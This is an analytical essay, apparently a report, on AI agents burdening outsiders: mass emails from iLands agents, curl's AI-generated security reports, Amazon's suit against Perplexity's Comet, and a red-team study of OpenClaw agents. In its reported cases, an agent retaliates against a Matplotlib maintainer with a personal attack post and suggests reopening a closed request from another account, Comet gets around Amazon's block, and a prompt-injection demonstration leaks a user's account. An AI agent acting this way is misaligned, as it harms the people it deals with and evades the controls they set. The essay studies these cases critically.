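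The finding about directives is plausible, though nobody outside the company can check it. It is also less conclusive than it seems, because PawLogic chose to charge agents for thinking, start them with a few dollars and let them email strangers from its own domain. Under those conditions, agents could send the emails without a directive. A user's instruction to earn money might not have counted as orchestration either.

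The unsubscribe link is an improvement, though a late one, since American law (CAN-SPAM) already requires commercial emails to offer a way to opt out. Koebler confirmed that a recipient can use it to refuse either one email or everything from iLands. The second option is more valuable, because without it Sebo would have had to unsubscribe about forty times, and the next agent to discover his research would still have emailed him. But even with this option, each person has to receive an unwanted email before they can opt out, and opting out has no effect on an agent like Tenner that runs its own mail server.

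Limits on individual agents do not address the problem Sebo had. Suppose iLands allowed each agent to email any given person only once. That would be stricter than most human etiquette, and it would satisfy Jay's rule about stopping after one message. With 27,000 agents, Sebo would still get 40 emails if one agent in 675 came across his work and thought of writing. The number of emails he gets depends on the number of agents multiplied by the chance that any one of them picks him. A cap on what each agent may send changes neither figure, and his mail would still double if the platform doubled in size.

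The agents harm one another. Sebo might answer the first email about AI consciousness thoughtfully, but he probably deletes the fortieth, so every extra sender lowers p for the rest. An agent that sees only its own outbox can't take this into account. Agents don't automatically share refusals either. Valdris made a note that Rascal had declined, but that doesn't stop another agent from pitching Rascal a different adventure. Complaining in public can bring more email. Fast Company reports that after Shevlin posted about his email on social media, more agents saw the post and wrote to him with questions.

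A limit per recipient would work better. If iLands let its agents send any one person a single email a week between them, Sebo would have received one instead of forty. The company is well placed to do this because, according to Tedium, the emails come from one domain. It would have to decide which agent gets the slot. Giving it to the first agent would reward speed, while choosing the best message would require the platform to judge what Sebo wants to read, which the agents judged badly. Agents should also check that the slot is free before doing their research, or 39 of them will pay for research they can't use.

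"Cross-agent deduplication" could mean this kind of limit. If it means only catching emails with identical text, it will miss most emails, because the agents write each one separately. Even a shared limit at iLands would not count messages from other platforms or from agents that people run at home, so a popular recipient could still get an email from each.

### The emails in December

By December the agents were still sending emails, mostly about their failure to make money. Koebler (2026), in *Viral AI Agents Obsessed With Explaining How Bad They Are at Making Money*, reports getting several a day and having hundreds in all. He had deliberately not unsubscribed, so his inbox is not evidence of whether the unsubscribe link works. But the volume suggests that, nearly three months after Tang's reply, iLands had either no limit on emails to one person or a very high one.

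One agent asked $600 for the story of how it covered a news beat for 78 days and earned nothing. At that price, one sale in 12,000 emails would cover the cost, though a higher price surely lowers the chance of finding a buyer. Another asked $300 for an account of its failure to open accounts on Reddit, Bluesky and Mastodon. Others reported 24 storefronts without a sale, or gave their remaining balance, which in one case was 601 iLands tokens, enough for two and a half days at the average rate.

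These emails are a biased sample, because an agent with customers has less reason to offer Koebler an article about having none. An unlucky agent could also go 78 days without a sale even if emailing was profitable on average. Still, the agents seem to depend on their owners. One wrote that every iLands token it had ever received came from "the one human who owns me", and another that its only buyer was the person who had created it. Some owners had already objected to the arrangement. Bloomfield's *Petition for Meaningful Changes to iLands* (2026), which had only 20 signatures, asked the company in September to help agents that can't support themselves and to let them take part without significant spending. Its complaint is about money, and it doesn't mention the people the agents write to. Lower running costs could mean fewer or more emails for those people, since an agent would have less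 need to sell but could afford to send more.

When Koebler asked PawLogic for comment, Tang looked through the platform's dealings with him and restarted some users' agents that had run out of money. A company spokesperson then talked to agents that had emailed Koebler, to let them "describe their own experiences". While writing the article, Koebler received a series of strange emails from agents and executives. He points out that this raises the question of who controls the agents. Users create and pay for them, but PawLogic can evidently restart one without waiting for its owner to pay, and could presumably also stop one from writing to a reporter.

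## Matplotlib and curl: unrequested contributions to open-source software

The iLands agents mostly asked for money. An agent that proposes an improvement to open-source software seems to be giving something, so the burden on the recipient is easier to miss. When Sage stopped the AI Village's agents from emailing strangers, the agents turned to proposing such improvements, and Binksmith banned that too within the hour.

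Anyone may read and reuse open-source code and propose changes to it, which GitHub calls pull requests. The project's maintainers, many of them volunteers, decide which changes to accept. A maintainer has to read each change, work out what else in the program it could break, test it, discuss it with the contributor, and then look after the new code for years. The contributor only needs to produce a change that appears to work. A wrong change can look much like a right one, so the maintainer can't save time by skimming. With agents, writing a change takes very little effort (c in the earlier formula), but they have done little to reduce the effort of reviewing it (r).

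### A faster line of code, and a refusal

Matplotlib is a library that many scientists use to draw charts in the programming language Python. One of its maintainers, Scott Shambaugh, had found a way to make it slightly faster. He described the fix in a GitHub issue, a public note about a problem or task, and left the work for a beginner. The project labels such tasks "good first issue" so that newcomers can learn how to contribute on a small but real task. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that describing the fix and measuring the gain took him longer than making the change would have.

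On 10 February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted the change from an account named crabby-rathbun. A stored copy of the pull request, Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, shows that the agent replaced one function for combining arrays of numbers with a faster equivalent wherever it judged the swap safe. The agent cited a 36% drop in running time, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds, and credited the measurement to Shambaugh's issue.

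Shambaugh closed the request, explaining that the issue was for human contributors. Matplotlib already required a human to take part in any new code contribution, to limit the burden on its volunteers. When an agent completes an issue meant for beginners, they also have one fewer to practice on.

Longterm Wiki reports that within about 30 to 40 minutes the agent had published "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story" on its blog and linked to it under the closed request. The post ran to about 1,100 words. *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent's own log of the episode, has a section headed "Counterattack". The agent had searched Shambaugh's record and found at least seven accepted changes that also improved performance. It accused him of hypocrisy because the project had accepted his 25% speed-up but closed "my 36% speedup", and it attributed his decision to ego and insecurity.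 It recorded "Research is weaponizable" as one of its lessons.

Shambaugh replied on the pull request, where he explained the policy, asked agents to read a project's rules before starting work, and wrote that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for its conduct. An attack like this would normally have led to an immediate ban, but he held off to see how the situation developed. The agent soon published an apology but left the attack online.

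About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked to its post rather than his. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him. The site withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh considers himself unusually well prepared, since he already knew how OpenClaw agents worked and could spend hours that day drafting a public reply. Refusing an unsolicited request normally limits how much of the recipient's time it takes, but the consequences of this one-line refusal took up much of his week.

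### The operator's instructions

Six days after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. In a statement that Shambaugh reproduces in part, the operator describes a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software. The operator switched the agent between models from several companies and ran it on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but not the people the agent dealt with.

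The operator had told the agent to check GitHub regularly for mentions of itself, respond to issues and blog often about its work. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and says they answered the agent's report of negative feedback only with "you should act more professional". The agent then kept running until the operator came forward. The operator's statement includes an apology that begins "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you", as quoted in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

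An OpenClaw agent takes its personality from SOUL.md, a text file that it reads at the start of a session and may edit. MJ Rathbun's file described the agent as "a scientific programming God!" and contained instructions to have strong opinions, push back when necessary and champion free speech. Another line read "Don't stand down". Under "The Only Real Rule", everything was allowed except being an asshole and leaking private material. Shambaugh is struck by how ordinary the file is, with none of the elaborate tricks that people use to get a model past its safety training.

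If the operator's account is true, the configuration gave the agent a blog, a habit of posting to it, permission to answer critics without asking, and a combative tone. The agent chose to investigate Shambaugh, put his name in the headline, speculate about his motives and post the link where his colleagues would see it. Those choices arguably broke the configuration's one rule about how to treat people. The configuration didn't make an attack inevitable, because other projects also flagged the agent's submissions and Shambaugh knows of no second attack. Measuring the effect of a line like "Don't stand down" would require repeating the same refusal many times, with and without the line.

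It isn't clear who wrote that line, and the operator doesn't know when it or the line about free speech was added to the file. Spelling mistakes such as "Your a scientific programming God!" suggest that a person wrote some of the file, but other passages read like a model's writing. The agent had also used Moltbook, a social network for agents, and could have rewritten parts of its file after reading posts there.

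Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent. GitHub's records show that the agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the attack came about eight hours into that period. The agent also researched and wrote long posts faster than a person could have. This is good evidence that it wasn't a person posing as an agent, but weaker evidence that no one instructed it, since the operator could have sent one short message at any point in those 59 hours. Only the operator could have the logs that would settle the question. Outsiders also don't know who the operator is, which model wrote the post, or what SOUL.md contained at each stage.

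Shambaugh argues that it makes little difference to victims whether the agent acted alone or its operator wanted the attack, because personal attacks have become easy to produce and hard to trace either way. That seems right about the harm, but the remedy depends on which it was. Having the operator approve each post would restrain an agent that acted alone, but not an operator who wanted the attack. In that case, somebody has to be able to trace the agent to a person, and Shambaugh wants rules that make this possible and hold operators liable.

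The operator conceded that unwanted pull requests use up maintainers' time, but thought that at worst a maintainer could close the request and block the account. That is hard to accept after what happened to Shambaugh. Blocking might not have worked either, since the agent, according to Longterm Wiki, suggested closing the request and reopening it from a different account.

### curl: worthless reports, then too many good ones

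Matplotlib's maintainers could have ignored the agent's speed-up with little harm, but a maintainer who deletes a security report unread may leave users exposed. curl, a program and library for transferring data over the internet, has perhaps thirty billion installations, according to project leader Daniel Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). Its security reports come largely from people using AI tools, rather than from agents acting alone like MJ Rathbun, but they put the same strain on the people who read them.

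For years curl paid bug bounties to people who found vulnerabilities. The project also received plausible AI-written reports of flaws that don't exist, which maintainers call slop. By July 2025, Stenberg was writing in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) about how these reports hurt and exhausted the team. In January 2026, seven reports arrived within 16 hours. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability (It's FOSS, 2026).

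Before he gave up on the bounty, Stenberg tried several other remedies, which he described in a talk reported by the Linux news site LWN. He added a question to the submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI. People answered honestly for three or four reports, then stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. He also shamed them publicly, which helped somewhat. At the end of January, curl stopped paying for reports.

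Slop disappeared over the following months, but reports arrived more often. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* quotes Stenberg as saying that the slop reports are "gone" and that he gets more and more really good ones, almost all produced with AI. He says what he calls "high quality chaos" began around March. In May, in a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Stenberg wrote that curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. The reports were long and detailed. He was working more than ever, and his wife had said she was concerned about his hours.

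The reports improved after curl ended its bounty, but Stenberg mainly credits better tools. He is probably right, because maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js described the same change, which the end of curl's bounty can't explain. Ending the payments may still have deterred some people who were sending junk in the hope of cash, but it didn't reduce the total number of reports.

A better report doesn't necessarily describe a vulnerability. The available counts for 2026 are small and come from different kinds of source:

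| Period or source in 2026 | Received | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours in January | 7 reports | 0 |
| Week ending 11 April | 7 reports | 1 |
| OSS-Scanner, an AI scanning tool | 45 findings | 5 |

The April figures come from Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, who says the quality was high even though many reports described plain bugs or unclear documentation. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) classes 36 of the tool's 45 findings as ordinary bugs. One finding was so wrong that following its advice would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. The tool's 11% confirmation rate was below the average for reports that year, about 43% of which had turned out to be ordinary bugs. Ordinary bugs are worth fixing, but they don't need a security team's immediate attention.

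As an illustration, if three people each spent an hour on every report, seven reports would take 21 hours, more than half of one person's working week. In the April week, that time would have yielded one confirmed vulnerability. A higher share of valid reports also means more work, because the team must fix each flaw and prepare its announcement. Eighteen vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release by 12 June, up from thirteen a week earlier, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

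Few maintainers would choose not to know about vulnerabilities in their software. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced that curl would bring its October release forward by a few weeks because one report had exposed a significant flaw. The release would also fix twenty-one lesser vulnerabilities. Together, the 2026 reports may well be worth more than everything people put into producing and checking them. That is much harder to believe of the iLands emails. But only a handful of people check the curl reports, which benefit curl's users everywhere.

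### The rules projects have tried, and their cost to newcomers

The simplest response is to ban agents, as Matplotlib and The Carpentries have done. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* now prohibits agents from opening issues, submitting pull requests or commenting, though people may use AI to understand the code, look for ideas or proofread their own words. The *Generative AI Contributions Policy* of The Carpentries, one of the organisations that the AI Village's agents thanked, also rejects AI-generated solutions to good first issues. Newcomers who write their own code lose little under these rules unless a maintainer mistakes their work for an AI's. That could happen to someone who writes stiff English, since Matplotlib rejects low-value work that its maintainers "believe" to be AI-generated.

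Some AI rules, adopted or proposed, apply only to newcomers. The *Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy* would bar first-time contributors to SciPy, a scientific library, from writing code with AI. A participant in that discussion quotes the policy of mypy, a tool for checking Python programs. The policy is neutral about AI in general, but mypy's maintainers close newcomers' pull requests if a model wrote most of the code. They say they want long-term contributors who understand the project. Such rules disadvantage competent programmers who are new to a project, since they must work without tools that established contributors may use.

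Disclosure is a lighter requirement. Matplotlib asks contributors in its pull request form whether and how they used AI. SunPy, a solar physics library, also asks how they checked the result, so that maintainers aren't the main filter for AI errors. An honest newcomer can answer in a few minutes, but may then face more suspicion than someone who lies. curl's experience suggests that many contributors will lie once they see that honesty puts them at a disadvantage.

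Projects can also require a named human to answer for the work. A Matplotlib maintainer told MJ Rathbun that the project expects whoever runs an agent to review its code. Requiring review restores some of the human effort that used to limit submissions, and it would have ruled out an operator who replied "you respond, dont ask me". Maintainers can't directly confirm that someone has read the code, but they can ask that person questions about it. Requiring a legal name would also exclude newcomers who have good reasons to use a pseudonym, though a project can do little to hold someone accountable if it knows only their pseudonym.

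Under a vouching scheme, an established contributor must endorse a newcomer before the project will consider their work. This would probably have stopped MJ Rathbun at the start. It is also the hardest of these rules on honest beginners, because people who know nobody in the project would struggle to get an endorsement, and they are the people "good first issues" are meant to attract. Members might also endorse strangers carelessly if refusing felt rude.

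Matplotlib limits submissions more gently. It asks new contributors to see their first pull request through before opening a second, and most beginners have only one to offer. But an agent can follow this rule and still submit to a hundred projects, and a hundred new accounts can each send one pull request to the same project. Limits on each iLands agent would leave the same gap.

### Should maintainers judge the code alone?

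MJ Rathbun wrote in its log that maintainers should "Judge code on merit, not contributor identity". This argument is better than the agent's conduct. A correct fix works equally well whoever wrote it, and open-source projects have long accepted code from strangers without asking for credentials. A project that refused everything involving AI would also lose good work. Even before the improvement in 2026, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

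Judging the content takes the most work, however. A rule about who may submit lets a maintainer decline a contribution without reviewing it, but it means refusing some good ones. Content also matters more for some contributions than for others. A vulnerability in curl endangers users no matter who finds it, so maintainers have a strong reason to read the report. Shambaugh, by contrast, could have made the small Matplotlib speed-up himself in less time than he spent describing it, and he left it undone so that a person could learn from it.

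The maintainers eventually considered the code on its merits and decided that the gain was too fragile and too dependent on the machine running the code to be worth having. One reader of Shambaugh's blog objected that he could have avoided the quarrel by giving this reason at the start, and that a human beginner would have wasted the effort too. Another replied that a beginner would at least have learned from the feedback. But the maintainers reached the technical reason only through further discussion, after Shambaugh had closed the request. He could tell at once that the contributor was an agent.

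## Amazon v. Perplexity: agents and crawlers at websites that did not invite them

Matplotlib's ban on agents works only if agents read and obey it. Websites have relied on much the same arrangement since 1994, when the programmer Martijn Koster proposed robots.txt, a file that lists where visiting software may go on a site. He meant it for crawlers, which are programs that follow links from page to page and copy what they find, usually for a search engine. A shopping agent instead visits a store to buy something for one customer, such as dishwasher tablets. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over whether such an agent may enter its store without Amazon's permission.

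### robots.txt and the user-agent line

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published one for robots.txt in 2022 under the name RFC 9309. A site puts the file at a fixed address, and a crawler should read it before it fetches anything else. A short file might look like this:

```
User-agent: ExampleTrainingBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
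Disallow: /account/
```

In the first two lines, the site's owner asks a crawler called ExampleTrainingBot to stay out of the whole site. In the last two, the owner asks every other crawler to avoid addresses that begin with /account/. A crawler follows the group that names it, or the group with the asterisk if none does.

RFC 9309 states that the rules in robots.txt are not a form of access authorisation. The server delivers the page whether or not the visitor has read the file, so compliance is voluntary. In late 2025 Amazon disallowed ChatGPT-User, which fetches live information when someone asks ChatGPT a question, in its own robots.txt. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* points out that the bots can ignore the file. Amazon had already blocked the crawler that collects training text for OpenAI, according to Modern Retail's *The Amazon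 Effect* (2025), so it now treated a program that copies pages in bulk the same way as one that looks something up for a single person. Perplexity treats the two differently. Its documentation says that its lookup program generally ignores robots.txt because a user has asked for the page.

A site can also refuse to serve a program, but it has to recognise the program first. The usual clue is the user-agent line, which visiting software sends with each request to name itself. Chrome on a Windows computer sends something like this:

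```
User-Agent: Mozilla/5.0 (Windows NT 10.0; Win64; x64) AppleWebKit/537.36 (KHTML, like Gecko) Chrome/149.0.0.0 Safari/537.36
```

An agent could add "ExampleAgent/1.0" to the end of Chrome's user-agent line, but it could also send the line unchanged, and the server can't check. Chrome's line also names Mozilla and Safari. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former Mozilla engineer, explains that browsers began imitating each other because sites withheld features from browsers they didn't recognise. Two smaller browsers, Vivaldi and Brave, still send Chrome's line much of the time. So a misleading user-agent line is weak evidence of bad intent, though it can still get an agent past a block.

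### What Comet did in the store

In 2025, Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. A customer who has logged in to Amazon can ask the Assistant to find a product and buy it. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. The browser then clicks and types as the customer would. Amazon receives requests from the customer's own computer, under the customer's login. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, according to *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity.

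In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), traced the dispute to November 2024, when Perplexity was placing orders for its users through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself. This could make it difficult for those users to return a product. Kaba wrote that Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep agents out of the store until the companies agreed on terms. In August 2025 Amazon noticed Comet in customers' accounts, identifying itself as Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent and blocked Comet when Perplexity refused. Within 24 hours, by Amazon's account, a new version of Comet got around the block. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly changed the user-agent line to do so.

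In the letter of 31 October, Kaba demanded that Perplexity identify Comet's agent and respect whatever Amazon decided about agents in its store. Amazon went further in its public statement, saying it had repeatedly asked Perplexity to remove Amazon from Comet altogether. It compared Comet with food delivery apps, which it argued respect a restaurant's decision whether to take part.

Perplexity replied that the Assistant is the customer's software and has no intent beyond the customer's instructions. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and card number at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has entered Amazon's computers. On this view, an agent has the same permissions as its user. Atkins (2026) reports in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* that Perplexity also accused Amazon of trying to protect its own AI tools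 and "bombard" shoppers with advertisements.

### Two courts, two different questions

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order to keep Comet's agent out while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power Ventures kept sending messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, and the appeals court held it liable even though Facebook's users had agreed to share the promotion. Chesney's order never took effect because the appeals court paused it about a week later.

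On 4 August the Ninth Circuit appeals court threw out the order. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasoned that "whoever" means a person and that the Assistant is a tool, so it is the customer who accesses Amazon's computers. Perplexity receives screenshots and may send back instructions, but that alone is not access. He added that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary customers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity gain access, and that Congress was unlikely to have wanted this.

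The ruling is narrower than Rijo (2026) suggests in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, which concludes that no statute now lets retailers bar agent traffic. The panel was reviewing a temporary order on a limited record, and it applied two hacking laws to one browser. It said that it was not settling what happens if Perplexity exercises more control over the agent, or if someone brings another kind of claim. More importantly, it never decided whether a customer's permission can replace Amazon's. Chesney had answered that question in Amazon's favour, but the Ninth Circuit didn't reach it because, in its view, Perplexity had not entered Amazon's computers and so did not need permission.

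The distinction between a customer using a tool and Perplexity entering the site is also less clear than it seems. At the hearing, Amazon's lawyer argued that the shopping stops if the connection to Perplexity is cut, so the customer can't be the only one doing it. Educated Guesswork replies that Perplexity could ship a smaller model inside the browser, and the shopping would then continue without that connection. Amazon would probably still object. The same post points out that a company could use a browser on someone's computer to make requests the user never asked for. Most engineers would then say that the company was visiting the site. On this view, it matters who decides what the browser does, and the location of the computers doesn't reliably show that.

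By that test, the ruling fits Comet better than it fits some of the agents in earlier sections. A Comet customer asks for a particular purchase from a particular shop, but nobody on iLands asked for an email to Jeff Sebo, as far as anyone outside the company knows. Calling that agent its user's tool would attribute to the user a decision they may never have made.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Smith had noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, and on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead of hacking law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that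 its own servers contradicted. If Amazon can prove that, and if the point concerns how Comet reaches the store, it could reopen the question of who enters the store, because Smith answered it only on the facts he had then.

In the same few days Amazon blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violates Amazon's conditions, "to which our customers have agreed". That the customers are the ones who agreed complicates a contract claim, because Amazon would much rather sue the companies that make the agents, and it will have to show that those companies also have obligations to it. By late September Amazon was using technical blocks against one agent and a contract claim against another, and no court had finally decided whether it may require agents to get its permission.

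### Whose permission does an agent need?

The customer has agreed to use Comet, and Amazon has agreed to serve the customer. The companies disagree about whether the agent also needs Amazon's permission. The case is less clear than that of Rob Pike, who had no dealings with the AI Village before its agent wrote to him.

Educated Guesswork makes a good case for the customer. Executives have long had assistants to run errands, and an agent could give the same help to people who can't afford an assistant. People already use browsers to block advertisements, enlarge text or translate a page without asking the site. Browsers are called user agents because they are supposed to act for the user. Sellers pay Amazon to place "sponsored" products high in the search results, so its interests differ from those of its customers, who might well choose an agent that skips these products. If a site's terms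 could make a software company liable for what its users choose to run, a site could also forbid ad blockers and sue the makers of browsers that include one. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, worries about journalists and researchers who study platforms with tools that volunteers let into their accounts.

Amazon's best argument, I think it fair to say of the dispute as a whole, is not the comparison with restaurants.

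A restaurant has to cook the food that a delivery app orders, whereas Comet uses pages that Amazon already serves to anyone. Scale is a better argument against Comet. A human assistant shops for one employer, but a single update to Comet can change how all its users shop overnight. A mistake in that update will recur in every account, and customers who receive the wrong product will probably complain to Amazon.

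Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text on a page that the model mistakes for an instruction from the user. A dishonest seller could hide such text in a product photo. Educated Guesswork describes a demonstration by Brave in which Comet, asked to summarise a Reddit page, gave an attacker access to the user's Perplexity account and email. The Ninth Circuit found Amazon's evidence of danger to its own store weak, because only one of the risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. Still, a shop should be able to ask which of its visitors are agents before a fraud occurs.

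Amazon has shopping agents of its own. Alexa for Shopping now answers queries in Amazon's search bar by default (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push*, 2026), and "Buy for Me", an experimental agent, completes purchases from other retailers inside Amazon's app (PYMNTS, *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand*). Amazon also has an advertising business worth $68.6 billion, which depends on people looking at its pages (PPC Land, *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*, 2026). If large sites may refuse any outside agent, a new company has to negotiate with its strongest competitors before its product is much use. A small shop's refusal does far less damage, because the shop mostly loses its own sales.

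Amazon therefore has a stronger claim to be told about agents than to exclude them all. Unfortunately, Amazon can easily exclude the agents it is told about. Smith notes in the opinion that an honest user-agent line would let Amazon block the Assistant, which gives Perplexity the same reason to keep quiet that Tenner had when websites turned it away. Agents would have less reason to hide if a site as large as Amazon could exclude them only for something they had done, such as overloading its servers or placing fraudulent orders. But someone would have to judge Amazon's reasons for excluding an agent, and Amazon would have a strong incentive to find such reasons.

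### What automated visits cost a site

The best-known measurements concern bulk crawling. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth it used for image and video downloads had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of automated programs. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages close to readers, but requests for obscure pages have to go to a central data centre, which takes more resources. People mostly read popular pages, so crawlers, which request pages regardless of popularity, send a larger share of their requests to the data centre. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic. If the two shares cover comparable traffic, a bot's page view was roughly three and a half times as likely as a person's to be resource-intensive.

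Read the Docs, which hosts manuals for software projects, reported in July 2024 that one crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes in May, almost 10 of them in a single day. The bandwidth cost more than $5,000, or about 7 cents per gigabyte. At that rate, an agent that loads 100 megabytes of pages while shopping for one customer costs the shop less than a cent, and the customer might have loaded as much without the agent.

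More recent figures show visits for individual users growing quickly, though they measure traffic, not cost. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for websites, reported in December 2025 that AI crawling in response to users' actions had increased more than fifteenfold during the year, while crawling for training still made up most of the total. Visits for users can also come in bursts, even if a person prompted each one. In mid-2025 Fastly, a competitor of Cloudflare, recorded a peak of 39,000 requests a minute to one site from a program that fetches pages for users.

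Server load explains little of Amazon's complaint. Chesney accepted that Amazon had spent well over $5,000 dealing with Comet, but her examples were hours employees spent detecting and blocking it. Kaba wrote that Amazon could have avoided this work if Perplexity had been open about its agent, but Amazon could also have avoided it by letting the agent in. In the earlier formula, these hours are part of r, the recipient's cost, but they arise from the dispute over permission and would mostly disappear if the dispute were settled. If an agent ignores a sponsored product and buys a cheaper one, Amazon loses advertising revenue and the customer saves money, so much of that loss is a transfer rather than waste.

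### Signed requests

Since anyone can copy a user-agent line, a site that wants to admit some agents and refuse others needs better proof of identity. An IETF working group called Web Bot Auth has been developing one since 2025. The operator of an agent creates two matching keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a standard address on its own website. For each request, the agent uses the private key to compute a signature over details such as the site's name and the signature's expiry time. It sends the signature with a pointer to the published key, which the site fetches and uses to check the signature. An impostor without the private key can't produce a valid signature, and a signature copied from one site doesn't work at another. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its requests in much this way.

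Comet would be harder to fit into this scheme because it runs on the customer's computer. If Perplexity put its private key in every copy of the browser, someone would soon extract it, so the browser would have to request signatures from Perplexity's servers. A signature also identifies only the operator. Proving that a customer authorised the purchase would take a separate credential naming whoever the agent acts for. A signature doesn't show that the agent behaves well either, since a spammer can register a domain and sign everything it sends.

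It also does not oblige anyone to sign. An agent that sends no signature and uses Chrome's user-agent line looks much like a person with a browser. A site that wants to catch such agents might demand proof from all unsigned visitors, and people would then have to pass more tests to read a page. Sites can more reliably refuse the agents that do sign. If Comet signed its requests, for example, Amazon could recognise it at once and still turn it away.

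### Charging for each request

The web's technical standards have long included a response code, 402, that means "Payment Required", but for decades hardly anyone used it. In July 2025, Cloudflare began using it for Pay per Crawl, a scheme that lets sites charge crawlers. When a crawler requests a page, the server replies with code 402 and a price. To get the page, the crawler repeats the request with a line agreeing to pay. It can skip a step by including a maximum price in its first request. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it on to the site. Crawlers must sign their requests so that one can't run up charges in another's name.

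With a charge of f per page, the sender's condition becomes p × v > c + f. If the site sets f equal to its own cost r, the visitor has a reason to skip pages that aren't worth that cost. A small charge also adds up to much more for bulk crawling than for single visits, so the site doesn't have to tell them apart. At a tenth of a cent per page, copying ten million pages costs $10,000, while an agent that reads twenty pages to choose a kettle pays two cents.

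The site has to know r to set the charge well, and r varies. A page that Wikimedia has stored near its readers costs almost nothing to serve, and an obscure one costs more. Charges also give dishonest visitors another reason to pose as people, who pay nothing. A site doesn't have to base the price on its costs, either. Amazon could let its own agent in free and charge a rival's agent $50 a visit, which would keep the rival out as effectively as a block.

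## Two live tests in which messages between agents would not stop

A charge per page makes visitors pay for some of the work they cause a website, but no similar charge applies when agents write to one another. Each agent reads and answers at its own principal's expense, so a person who starts a conversation between two agents may pay for none of it. In early 2026, two groups of researchers, one at a university and one at Microsoft, deliberately provoked agents into such exchanges.

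### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February trying to break six OpenClaw agents. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, with an email account, files that served as its memory, and access to the chat service Discord. It could also use a shell to run almost any command on its machine, and could rewrite its own instructions. Each agent's owner was both its principal and its operator.

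The set-up was riskier than OpenClaw's security guidance recommends. OpenClaw agents aren't meant to deal with several users, and people the owner doesn't trust shouldn't be able to message them directly. The team was also looking for single examples of failure, not measuring how often failures happen. The results are good evidence that these failures can occur, but weak evidence of how common they are in ordinary use.

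An agent kept replying to emails it had already answered, though no one had provoked it. The team had told it to check its email and respond when appropriate. A person would assume that "when appropriate" rules out answering the same email twice. The team first had the agent devise its own way of tracking its replies, then restricted it to unread emails. They took several days to get the instruction right. Anyone who runs an agent at home could write the same instruction, and the repeated replies would go to whoever had emailed them.

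### Four attempts to start a loop

The tests of wasted resources grew out of a false alarm. Some agents seemed to be replying to each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut down one called Flux. It turned out that a person had been stepping in every few messages to make them write more. The team then tried to produce a real loop on Discord, with someone other than the owner giving the instructions.

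This person began by asking an agent called Ash to look for recently changed files and to keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash found one file, checked again at growing intervals for about three minutes, then recognised the end point in the request and stopped.

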